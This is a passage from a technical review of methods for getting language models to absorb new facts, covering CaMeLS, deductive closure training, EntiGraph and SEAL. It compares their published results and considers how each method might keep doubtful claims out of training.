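The experiments in the previous section repeated short questions and answers until the model had learned them, but a model fine-tuned on a new document only once usually learns very little from it. Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning on a stream of articles barely improved a model's answers to questions about those articles, even with a well-chosen learning rate. They propose Context-aware Meta-learned Loss Scaling (CaMeLS), in which a second, small model sets the weight $w_t$ of every token. It learns to set these weights from how much an update on each token helps the first model answer questions.

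### Why one reading teaches so little

Suppose a slightly out-of-date model is fine-tuned on "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest ...". Sunak was a well-known politician before taking office, so the model may already give "Rishi" a fairly high probability. It will give "Reports" a low probability however up to date it is, because almost any word can begin a sentence. If the probabilities were 0.2 for "Rishi" and 0.001 for "Reports", the losses would be 1.6 and 6.9, with the larger loss on the uninformative word. A news article contains many such words, and Hu and colleagues hypothesise that the combined gradient from them drowns out the gradient from the few words that carry facts.

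Newer models than those of 2023 also show poor uptake of new facts. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a single gradient step on a new fact left the model no better than if it had never seen it. After twenty passes over thirty facts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model recalled all of them in their original wording but only half when the wording changed. These results don't show that noisy words cause the poor uptake.

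Hu and colleagues wanted to learn which tokens are useful to train on, rather than pick out the factual words by a rule such as training only on names and dates. Nobody has labelled every token in a news archive with its usefulness, so they defined a token as useful if a gradient step on it makes the model better at answering questions about the surrounding document.

### The two loops

Training requires documents $x$, each with a question $q$ and an answer $y$. It also requires a proxy model with weights $\theta$, which stands in for the larger model that the trainer will eventually update. Both the proxy and the weighting model are versions of DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. The weighting model, with parameters $\phi$, reads the document and assigns a weight to each token. The proxy then takes one step on the weighted loss $L$. This is the inner loop:

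$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, w_\phi(x))$$

Next, the updated proxy answers the question without seeing the document. The outer loss measures how well it does:

$$L_{\text{outer}} = -\log p_{\theta'}(y \mid q) + c_{\text{loc}}\sum_i KL\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^i_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x^i_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term is small when the proxy has learned the answer from the update. The second, the locality term, compares the proxy's next-token predictions before and after the update at every position $i$ in an unrelated piece of web text, $x_{\text{loc}}$. This penalises updates that change the model's general behaviour. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 and $c_{\text{loc}}$ to 0.1.

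The outer loop then changes $\phi$ to reduce $L_{\text{outer}}$, which means differentiating through the inner update. Write $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$. Leaving out the averaging constant, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{outer}}}{\partial w_t} = -\alpha\,\big\langle \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{outer}},\; \nabla_\theta \ell_t \big\rangle$$

A token's weight should rise if learning that token improves the proxy's answer, and fall if it worsens it. For a question about the prime minister, learning "Rishi" should improve the answer, while learning "Reports" should barely affect the answer and slightly worsen the locality term.

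A real stream contains thousands of documents, so training on isolated updates would be poor preparation. Each round of training therefore makes six inner updates in a row before measuring the outer loss, and most rounds start from the proxy that the previous round left behind. (SEAL, the subject of a later section, also has an inner update and an outer loop that judges it, but its outer loop teaches a model to write training text.)

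After this training, the trainer needs no more questions. The weighting model reads each new document and supplies the weights, and the large model takes a training step using them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, this process took 782 milliseconds per document, compared with 773 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### How much the weights help

Hu and colleagues tested CaMeLS on three question-answering datasets. StreamingQA uses whole news articles of about 510 tokens each, SQuAD uses Wikipedia paragraphs, and ArchivalQA uses short passages from the *New York Times*. The model read between 1,170 and 3,001 texts in a stream before answering any questions about them.

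The experiments compared CaMeLS with uniform weights, with and without extra question-answering practice afterwards, and with two rules. One rule trains only on salient spans, such as names and dates. The other uses TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare across the collection. CaMeLS generally did best. On StreamingQA, it raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 31% for GPT-2 XL and 19% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, relative to each model's starting score.

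Those gains start from a very low base. Two later groups retrained the methods and published absolute scores: Tack, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts*, and Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026), in *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*. The table gives F1 out of 100 for GPT-2 XL, with the 2024 figure first in each cell:

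| | StreamingQA | SQuAD | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 7.5 / 9.1 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 10.8 / 10.5 |
| Salient spans | 9.4 / 11.3 | 6.7 / 8.7 | 14.1 / 13.7 |
| CaMeLS | 11.7 / 11.2 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 15.7 / 14.0 |
| Frozen model with a memory bank | 15.4 / 12.0 | 12.6 / 10.1 | 17.1 / 15.5 |

CaMeLS clearly beats uniform weights in both sets of runs, but its lead over salient spans is less certain. In the 2026 runs, the two were level on StreamingQA and close on ArchivalQA. The last row is Tack and colleagues' own method, which stores a compressed form of each document without changing the model's weights. Giving the model the text itself works far better than any of these methods. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL to answer with a retrieved document in its prompt, it scored 68 on ArchivalQA, and adding CaMeLS raised that to 71.

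#### Transfer to larger models

A weighting model trained with the DistilGPT-2 proxy also improved GPT-J-6B, which is more than 70 times the proxy's size. Replacing the proxy with a somewhat larger one made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that the weights reflect how important a word is in the text rather than anything particular to the proxy.

Transfer is also a practical necessity. Differentiating through an update takes so much memory that Tack and colleagues couldn't train CaMeLS directly on Llama 2 7B with an 80-gigabyte GPU, and a small proxy has to share the large model's tokenizer. (*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) applies a cheaper way of computing such gradients to CaMeLS.)

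Transfer between datasets is weaker. Hu and colleagues report that a weighting model trained on one dataset usually still beat the baselines on another. But in Tack and colleagues' runs, a model trained on StreamingQA scored 13.4 on ArchivalQA, slightly below the salient-spans rule.

#### Nearly a mask

Most of the learned weights fall into two clusters, one high and one low, and proper nouns and numbers get high weights most often. When Hu and colleagues rounded every weight to the highest or lowest value, accuracy fell only slightly. So a yes-or-no decision for each token, which is close to a loss mask, keeps most of the benefit.

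Giving each token the average weight for its part of speech, or a random weight drawn from tokens of the same kind, worked worse than using uniform weights or only slightly better than the starting model. The weighting model must therefore be using context, and not part of speech alone, to decide which names and numbers matter.

#### Forgetting

To measure forgetting, Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on unrelated questions after every 200 articles. Accuracy declined gradually under every method. It declined least with CaMeLS at the learning rate that suited most methods, but the methods differed little at a lower learning rate. CaMeLS also produced a larger initial gain on questions about an article the model had just been trained on, and more of that gain remained as training continued.

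Even so, the model lost much of what it had learned. Tack and colleagues measured F1 on the first 200 documents after the model had processed 1,400 more. CaMeLS retained 70.8% of the original score, compared with 96.2% for the memory bank.

### Learned weights after CaMeLS

The closest successor is Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024), in *Train-Attention*. They also train a weighting model on the effect of one update, but they drop the locality term and start from the original model each time. Their test used 500 facts that the models got wrong beforehand and 500 that they got right, with up to 30 passes over documents containing the new facts. The results for Llama 2 7B, using a memory-saving form of LoRA, were:

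| Token weights | New facts learned | Old facts kept | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.5% | 81.7% | 16 |
| Chosen by high prediction error | 14.1% | 82.2% | 18 |
| Learned | 42.9% | 89.8% | 4 |
| Answer word only | 54.7% | 90.0% | 17 |

For the last row, a reference point, the researchers marked the answer word by hand and masked everything else. The model learned almost five times as many new facts as with uniform weights and also forgot less. Some of the forgetting under ordinary training must therefore come from updates on words that don't teach the tested facts. The second row shows that prediction error helps little in finding the right words. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting model is biased towards the kind of question it was trained on and needs documents paired with tasks. They suggest that a language model could write the tasks where none exist.

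Some later methods keep the outer test but learn something other than token weights. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes how to learn starting parameters from which a gradient step on a text has the same effect as reading it in the prompt. In *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), Su, Kang and colleagues learn the starting values of a LoRA adapter and the size of the steps. They store one gradient for each passage, apply the relevant ones to answer a question, and then remove them. A trainer who came to doubt a passage could delete its gradient, but this would also remove the passage's true sentences.

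Token weights learned through an update are also used in distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. *MetaOPD* (2026) trains its weighting network on how well the student predicts reference solutions after a trial update. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) selects weights that increase the trained student's reward, including negative weights, which reverse a token's signal. Neither paper is about absorbing new facts.

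The SFT weighting rules that Wang and colleagues survey in *PriFT* typically rely on the model's own predictions, not on the effect of an update. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) give more weight to tokens of medium confidence, and criticise rules that favour likely tokens for suppressing what the model has yet to learn. Their rule would probably favour "Rishi" over "Reports", as CaMeLS does. It would also tend to give little weight to "Hubbard County", to which the model assigns a very low probability.

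Learned weights can also help remove knowledge. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) describes a method that takes one set of texts to forget and another to retain, and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each token in the first set. The weight is high if the model can unlearn the token without getting worse on the second set, so names and dates tend to get high weights and grammatical words low ones. The trainer has to label the unwanted texts, but not the unwanted words within them.

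### Could the same training keep doubtful facts out?

CaMeLS is a precedent for learning a mask from the effects of an update, without labels on individual tokens. But it is designed to help a model take in facts, so it gives high weights to the names and numbers that carry them. A mask on doubtful facts would remove many of those words.

Its training also doesn't check whether the document is true, since the reference answer is whatever the document implies. If a document placed Benedict in Portugal, the reference answer would be Portugal, and the outer loss would favour a high weight on that word.

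Hu and colleagues did not try an outer loss that also scored truth, so what follows is analysis rather than a finding. The simplest change would be to replace $y$ with an answer verified independently of the document. For the Benedict document, that answer is Hubbard County. A step towards "Portugal" would then increase the outer loss, so training would lower the word's weight. If a document gave the right county, training would raise the weight of the county's name.

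On new documents, however, the weighting model receives only the text, and the true and false sentences about Benedict look alike. The model might learn that hedged or poorly sourced passages are less reliable, but it couldn't detect an annotator's isolated slip. The trainer would also have to supply evidence, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a second document. That evidence would then determine most of the selection, and the weighting model would mainly find the words that express each claim.

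Non-negative weights also couldn't correct the arthritis belief. Negative weights could weaken it, but that would be risky for a claim that might be true.

A weighting model trained with a small proxy should transfer to larger models more easily when it excludes unreliable facts than when it excludes unknown ones. If it were trained to exclude whatever DistilGPT-2 hasn't learned, it would mask many facts that a larger model has learned.

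For claims that nobody can verify, a different outer loss might work better. The trainer could write a question $q_d$ about each doubtful claim in the training documents and add the penalty

$$KL\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q_d)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q_d)\big)$$

This penalty is the locality term applied to the doubtful question. It requires a list of doubtful claims but no verified answers, and it is smallest when the update leaves the model's answer unchanged. It could also reduce the weight of words that a hand-made mask would miss, such as advice to stop that follows a masked sentence about arthritis. The penalty would lower the weight of that advice if learning it strengthened the link with arthritis.

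## Deductive closure training: checking generated statements before learning them

Unlike CaMeLS, which treats each document as true and learns which of its words to train on, deductive closure training (DCT) can start from a doubtful statement and use the model's own assessment of its truth to decide whether to train on it. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, based the method on the observation that language models are often wrong about single facts but fairly reliable about how two statements relate. A model that can't correctly give Charlie Chaplin's age at death may still correctly classify "Chaplin lived between 1889 and 1977" as contradicting the claim that he lived in the 21st century. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them, and DCT tries to train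 the model on more of that closure.

### How the method selects statements

DCT begins with a seed document, usually a single sentence. Prompted with a few examples, the model writes some statements that follow from the seed and some that contradict it. (SEAL, the subject of the next section, reuses the request for implications.) DCT can then have the model recheck each statement against the seed and discard those that don't have the intended relation.

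The model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Its prompt contains a short list of statements labelled "true" or "false", followed by the one in question, and DCT compares the model's probabilities for the two labels. The resulting probability of being true is $p_j$ for statement $r_j$ and $p_s$ for the seed.

Next, DCT gives every statement a truth value $t_j$ of 1 or 0. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. Among the assignments that obey this rule, DCT picks the most probable:

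$$T^* = \arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j p_j^{\,t_j}\,(1-p_j)^{1-t_j}$$

The product includes the seed. Finally, the model trains on the statements with $t_j = 1$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_j t_j \log p_\theta(r_j)$$

So $t_j$ works like the token weight $w_t$, except that it applies to a whole statement. Akyürek and colleagues mention a version that replaces the hard zeros and ones with probabilities, which could give partial weights. When the task is to judge claims, DCT can also turn a rejected statement into a training example with the correct answer "false". That could correct an existing belief, which a loss mask can't do.

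#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the seed is the annotator's mistake, "Benedict is in Portugal", and the model writes one statement that follows from it and one that contradicts it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Statement | Role | Probability of being true | If the seed is true | If the seed is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedict is in Portugal. | Seed | 0.60 | true (0.60) | false (0.40) |
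| Benedict is the name of a place. | Implication | 0.95 | true (0.95) | true (0.95) |
| Benedict is in the United States. | Contradiction | 0.90 | false (0.10) | true (0.90) |
| Product | | | 0.057 | 0.342 |

On its own, the seed would pass, because the model rates it more likely true than false. But accepting it means rejecting a statement the model rates 90% likely. The last column favors rejecting the seed by six to one, so DCT drops the Portugal statement and trains on the other two. Without the contradiction, DCT would have kept the seed, by 0.57 to 0.38.

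Dividing the best score with the seed true by the best score with it false gives a general rule. DCT keeps the seed when

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\ \prod_{\text{implications}}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\Big)\ \prod_{\text{contradictions}}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}\Big) > 1$$

No factor in the two products can exceed 1, so the generated statements can count against the seed but never in its favour. If the model gave the true claim about Hubbard County a probability of 0.3, DCT would reject the claim however well its implications fitted. The rule also compares each statement only with the seed. If the model had written "Benedict is in Europe" as a further implication and given it a probability of 0.6, DCT would have rejected Portugal and then trained on both Europe and the United States.

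### When the model writes its own seeds

The unsupervised version needs no outside text. Akyürek and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write ten lists of ten factual claims, which left 93 after they removed duplicates, and used these as seeds. They tested the result on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other entities:

| Training data | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None, only examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
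| The model's own claims, if it rated them probable | 80.0% |
| Claims, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| The same, with the consistency step | 83.5% |
| The same, with the double-check as well | 83.7% |

The consistency step added six points, but most of the gain over prompting came from training on the model's own claims. The further rise from 80.0% to 83.5% is within the variation between runs. Some of the improvement may come from practice at judging claims.

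A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya grew up in the United States" and "Zendaya grew up in Scotland". The model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% after. The share of pairs in which it judged both claims correctly rose from 36.8% to 49.6%.

It may seem odd that a model can learn facts from its own text. Akyürek and colleagues prove that it can under two conditions, for a simplified version without the consistency step. Let $q$ be a new question with correct answer $a^*$, and let $q_0$ be a related seed question with correct answer $a_0^*$. The model must answer the seed questions correctly with probability at least $p^*$. Seeing a correct seed answer must also raise its chance on the new question by an average factor of at least $1/p^*$. Then

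$$p_{\text{DCT}}(a^* \mid q)\ \ge\ p^*\,\mathbb{E}_{q_0}\big[p_{\text{LM}}(a^* \mid q, q_0, a_0^*)\big]\ \ge\ p_{\text{LM}}(a^* \mid q)$$

A correct seed answer has to help by a factor of 1.25 if 80% of the seed answers are right, and by a factor of 10 if 10% are. The first condition relies on models usually being right about common questions, and Akyürek and colleagues cite TruthfulQA, the source of the arthritis example, as a possible exception.

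### When the trainer trusts the seed

When the seed is trusted, DCT fixes its truth value at 1, so the consistency step only discards generated statements that conflict with it. If the trainer trusted the Portugal claim, DCT would train the model on it, keep "Benedict is in Europe" and discard "Benedict is in the United States".

On CREAK, Akyürek and colleagues sampled 20 labelled claims and used the true ones as seeds. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.2% accuracy, DCT 80.6%, and DCT with the double-check 81.7%. These differences are again small compared with the variation between runs. Adding the unsupervised data brought accuracy to 84.9%. The supervised version scored lower than the unsupervised one, but it had only 40 generated statements to learn from, compared with 586, so its lower score doesn't show that labels are useless.

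The clearest gains came from teaching the model new facts. MQuAKE is a test that supplies counterfactual facts and asks questions that require combining them with other knowledge. In one form of DCT, the model first recalled facts related to the new one and then drew implications from both. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Method | 10 new facts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
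| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT, which edits selected weights | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo, which stores the facts outside the model | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| DCT with simple implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| DCT with simple implications and ones using related facts | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

DCT also helped with the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". After ordinary fine-tuning on the names of celebrities' parents, the model correctly named the child of a given parent 2.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% after DCT. Gains were much smaller on reversed descriptions of people.

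Because the MQuAKE facts are false, the table shows how well each method spreads a false fact through a model's other answers. DCT can also add new errors. When told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model concluded that Billups was born in Finland. Akyürek and colleagues judged only 30% of the simple implications in this test strictly logical, though they judged 78% plausible. On CREAK, 74 of 100 generated statements had the intended relation to their seed. The double-check kept 33 statements, of which 27 were valid. This raised the valid share from 74% to about 82% but discarded 47 valid statements.

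### Synthetic continued pretraining

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) also generates text that draws out what a source implies, but it starts from whole documents and has no step that rejects statements. Its algorithm, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then discuss how each pair or triplet of them relates in that document. If a book connects A with B in one chapter and B with C in another, EntiGraph can produce a text that connects A with C.

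EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to write 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. After training on this generated text, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals correctly without access to them, up from 39.5%. Training on the originals themselves made the model slightly worse, and training on paraphrases helped much less than training on EntiGraph's text. Giving retrieved passages to the model without this extra training worked better, at 60.4%, and giving them to the EntiGraph-trained model raised accuracy to 62.6%.

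Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the generator will stay faithful to the source. They checked some of the text generated for a few books by hand and found no factual errors. In a random sample of 150 sentences reported in Yang's later thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), about 53% were subjective, and the source supported 94.4% of the others. This audit was done after the fact and measured agreement with the source, which doesn't establish that a sentence is true, since some of the sources are science fiction.

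If an article contained the arthritis claim, a faithful generator would repeat it in many contexts, in a corpus about 350 times the size of the original. This variety makes true facts easier to learn, and it would presumably make the arthritis claim easier to learn too.

The generator doesn't have to be much stronger than the model being trained. Yang repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B writing the text, and accuracy still rose steadily, passing the 51.3% that GPT-4 Turbo scored without access to the books. But the sentence audit covered only the text GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

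### When the model shares the mistake

DCT would probably accept the arthritis claim. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim, 0.85 to the implication "knuckle-cracking is bad for your joints", and 0.1 to the contradiction "knuckle-cracking is harmless". These numbers are invented too, but any model with a settled false belief should produce similar ones. The ratio in the rule above is then 9, so the seed passes easily. The implication and the contradiction add no independent evidence, because their probabilities come from the same belief.

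Tan and colleagues tested a truth estimate much like DCT's, the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is right. They scored it by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, the ones a model repeats every time. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors and about as many of the self-consistent ones. (A later section covers more generally whether a model's confidence tracks truth.)

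Repeatedly training a model on its own judgements can worsen its performance. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers. Such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only if its confidence matches correctness. Performance rose at first and then fell with every such method they tried. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a model whose performance collapsed when it trained on its own majority answers but stayed stable when the researchers masked the wrong ones. This directly supports masking false targets, although the researchers needed the true answers to know what to mask. DCT as tested selects its data only once, so it avoids repeated training on the model's own judgements, but the model's initial bias can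 still affect the selection.

Checking for consistency can also select for something other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a later method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, and reports results comparable to those from human supervision. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a similar method that needs less compute, along with other unsupervised methods. Given political statements to sort by accuracy, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

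Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) ran the most direct test of a shared false belief in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n" in programming tasks. The model then wrote new tasks, attempted them, and trained on the attempts that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own program, the model gave the correct reading in at most 3% of its answers after training. When the key came from a copy of the model without the false belief, it gave the correct reading in 23% to 58% of its answers after three rounds.

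Even with a correct key, a second planted error, counting list positions from zero, barely changed in one run because the model almost never produced a correct attempt to learn from. As the model unlearned the first error, it also began to make mistakes on similar tasks that it had previously got right. A trainer who corrects one fact should therefore test related facts too.

A different model is the easiest outside check, but the evidence on how well it would work is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 9.6% and 87% figures aren't directly comparable,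 because the first includes questions that Llama answered correctly and the second counts only wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A second model should catch many of the first model's idiosyncratic mistakes, but the two are more likely to share a popular misconception such as the arthritis claim.

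Starting from verified facts is safer. If a trainer supplied "knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis" as a trusted seed, the model could generate the contradictory claim that it does, and DCT would discard that claim or train the model to label it false. *Logically consistent language models via neurosymbolic integration* describes a related method, which trains a model on a small set of known facts together with logical rules that its other beliefs must satisfy. The standard form of DCT has no suitable label for a claim that nobody can verify, because it must mark every statement as either true or false.

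## SEAL: training a model to write its own fine-tuning data

In DCT, a model draws implications from a statement and then judges which statements are true. SEAL keeps the first step and drops the second. Zweiger and colleagues instead train the model to write implications that make good training data, which they measure by fine-tuning the model on the implications and then testing it. They deliberately avoided relying on the model's own judgement, arguing that methods in which a model rewards itself are limited by its present ability to evaluate answers. They expect more from material that comes from outside the model, but that material has to be right, because nothing in SEAL checks it.

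A passage usually states each fact once, but according to Yang and colleagues, a model needs hundreds to thousands of different wordings to learn a fact. SEAL therefore has the model reword and extend the passage before learning it. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an article from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS, compares the resulting text to the study sheets that students make from their lecture notes.

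### How one round works

Suppose the passage is the answer about knuckle-cracking. A round of training would go as follows (the self-edit and the question are invented):

1. The model receives the passage as its context, $C$. The trainer also has questions and reference answers about the passage, $\tau$, which the model does not see at this stage.
2. The model writes a self-edit, $SE$. The prompt asks for "a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". The model might write "The sound does not come from bones rubbing together" and "People who crack their knuckles for years risk arthritis".
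3. The trainer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, using LoRA. This takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
4. The updated copy answers the questions without the passage. One of them might be "What makes the popping sound?"
5. A grader compares these answers with the reference answers, and the self-edit earns a reward if the update helped.
6. After doing this with several self-edits for each of many passages, the trainer throws the temporary copies away and fine-tunes the original model to write the self-edits that earned a reward.

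Step 6 is meant to make the model better at writing self-edits, not to teach it the passages. The model learns a new passage later, when it writes a self-edit about that passage and the trainer applies the update in step 3. No questions are needed then.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as an executable update procedure, which could in principle be arbitrary code that collects data or changes the software around the model. SEAL restricts self-edits to training text and training settings.

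Like SEAL, CaMeLS evaluates an update by the answers the model gives afterward, but it differentiates through the update, so its outer loss must be differentiable. SEAL only compares finished updates, so its reward can be any score, including one from a person or a fact-checking program. This matters if a trainer wants to reward truth.

### The objective and the reward

The outer loop minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{SE\sim LM_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid C)}\big[r(SE,\tau,\theta_t)\big]\Big]$$

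where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights in round $t$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of passages with their questions. In words, the model should write self-edits whose average reward is as high as possible. The basic reward is binary:

$$r(SE,\tau,\theta_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if training on } SE \text{ improves the model's performance on } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the experiment on facts, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter version, sampling five self-edits for each passage and rewarding only the one with the best test result. Since one of the five is always best, every passage supplies an example to imitate, and the model never learns to skip a passage.

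A self-edit's reward depends on the model's weights as well as on the text. The same ten sentences produce different updates from different starting weights, and they are of little use to a model that has already learned their content. A self-edit's recorded reward therefore becomes outdated as the outer loop changes the model. Some reinforcement learning methods save computation by reusing old records, but Zweiger and colleagues use the current model to write and score new self-edits in every round.

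They first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and found the training unstable. They settled on ReST-EM, which is a filtered form of imitation: sample some self-edits, discard those that earned nothing, and run ordinary SFT on the rest. With $N$ passages and $M$ self-edits for each, the gradient is approximately

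$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{RL} \approx \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\nabla\ell_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the reward of the $j$-th self-edit for passage $i$, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the SFT loss on that self-edit, summed over its tokens rather than averaged. The formula treats the reward as a constant, although it really depends on $\theta_t$. A self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum, and what remains is the SFT gradient on the good ones.

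The reward $r_{ij}$ acts like the token weight $w_t$ in the weighted loss, except that it takes a single value for the whole self-edit. If a self-edit contains nine good sentences and one false one, the model is trained to write all ten or none of them. A self-edit with a reward of zero adds nothing to the loss, so training does not directly discourage the model from writing bad self-edits.

### Learning facts from passages

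The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model easily understands the passages when they are in its prompt but can't reliably answer questions about them otherwise.

SEAL's outer training ran for two rounds, with 50 passages in each. Each self-edit went through three separate updates with different random seeds, and its score was the average. Each round took 750 updates in total. The test used 200 other passages with 974 questions. In the single-passage condition, the model trains on one passage and answers the roughly five questions about it. In the multi-passage condition, it writes five self-edits for each passage, trains on all of them in one run, and answers every question.

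The paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, exists in more than one version, and the multi-passage results differ between them. The first version gives 43.8% for SEAL with 200 passages. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reprints a later set of figures, from runs that updated all the weights, whereas the original runs used LoRA. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

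| Training data | One passage | 200 passages, first version | 200 passages, later figures | 2,067 passages, later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passage and untrained self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 46.4 |

Training on the passage alone has almost no effect, as in the CaMeLS experiments. Adding implications helps in every column, and training the model to write them adds another 2.8 to 7.6 points. The benefit carries over to large batches of passages, even though the outer loop scored updates on only one passage at a time.

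SEAL's advantage over GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, is less certain. Its lead in the single-passage test is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, and GPT-4.1's text does better in the later multi-passage figures. Still, the outer loop seems to have brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4.1 at this particular task, which is impressive after training on 100 passages.

#### Other prompts and longer self-edits

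The self-edits grew more detailed during training. In the example that Zweiger and colleagues print, the trained model's list is much longer than the original one, which raises the question of whether a prompt could simply have asked for more. They tested four other prompts in the single-passage condition. Two asked for a "long" or "very long" list of implications, one asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, and one asked for questions and answers:

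| Prompt | Before outer training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Inserting the word "long" into the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of outer training gave with the original prompt. The rewriting prompt did equally well without training. Both prompts also beat the 46.3% from GPT-4.1's implications, so GPT-4.1 might have scored higher with a better prompt too. However, before training, the very long lists did worse than the long ones.

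Outer training still improved results with every prompt. Zweiger and colleagues report a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but in their own figures the gain for the long-list prompt is only 2.5 points.

The success of rewriting is mildly good news for handling doubtful facts, because a rewritten passage should stay closer to its source than a list of "indirect" implications and so introduce fewer new errors. However, it would still repeat the arthritis claim in several wordings.

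#### What happens with more data

MIT EECS quotes Zweiger as hoping the model will learn to make a study sheet "that is the right length and has the proper diversity of information". Diversity turned out to be a weak point for SEAL. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 200-passage experiment with up to 3,200 generated texts per passage instead of five, about 120 million tokens in all. SEAL levelled off at 74.2%, while a set of seven fixed prompts, with no reinforcement learning, reached 91.3%, almost the same as the 91.4% the model scores when given the passage. Even plain rephrasing reached 86.9%.

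The most informative comparison uses one of the seven prompts, which asks for direct and indirect consequences of the text, much as SEAL's prompt does. Without outer training, this prompt alone reached 85.5% from only 22 million tokens.

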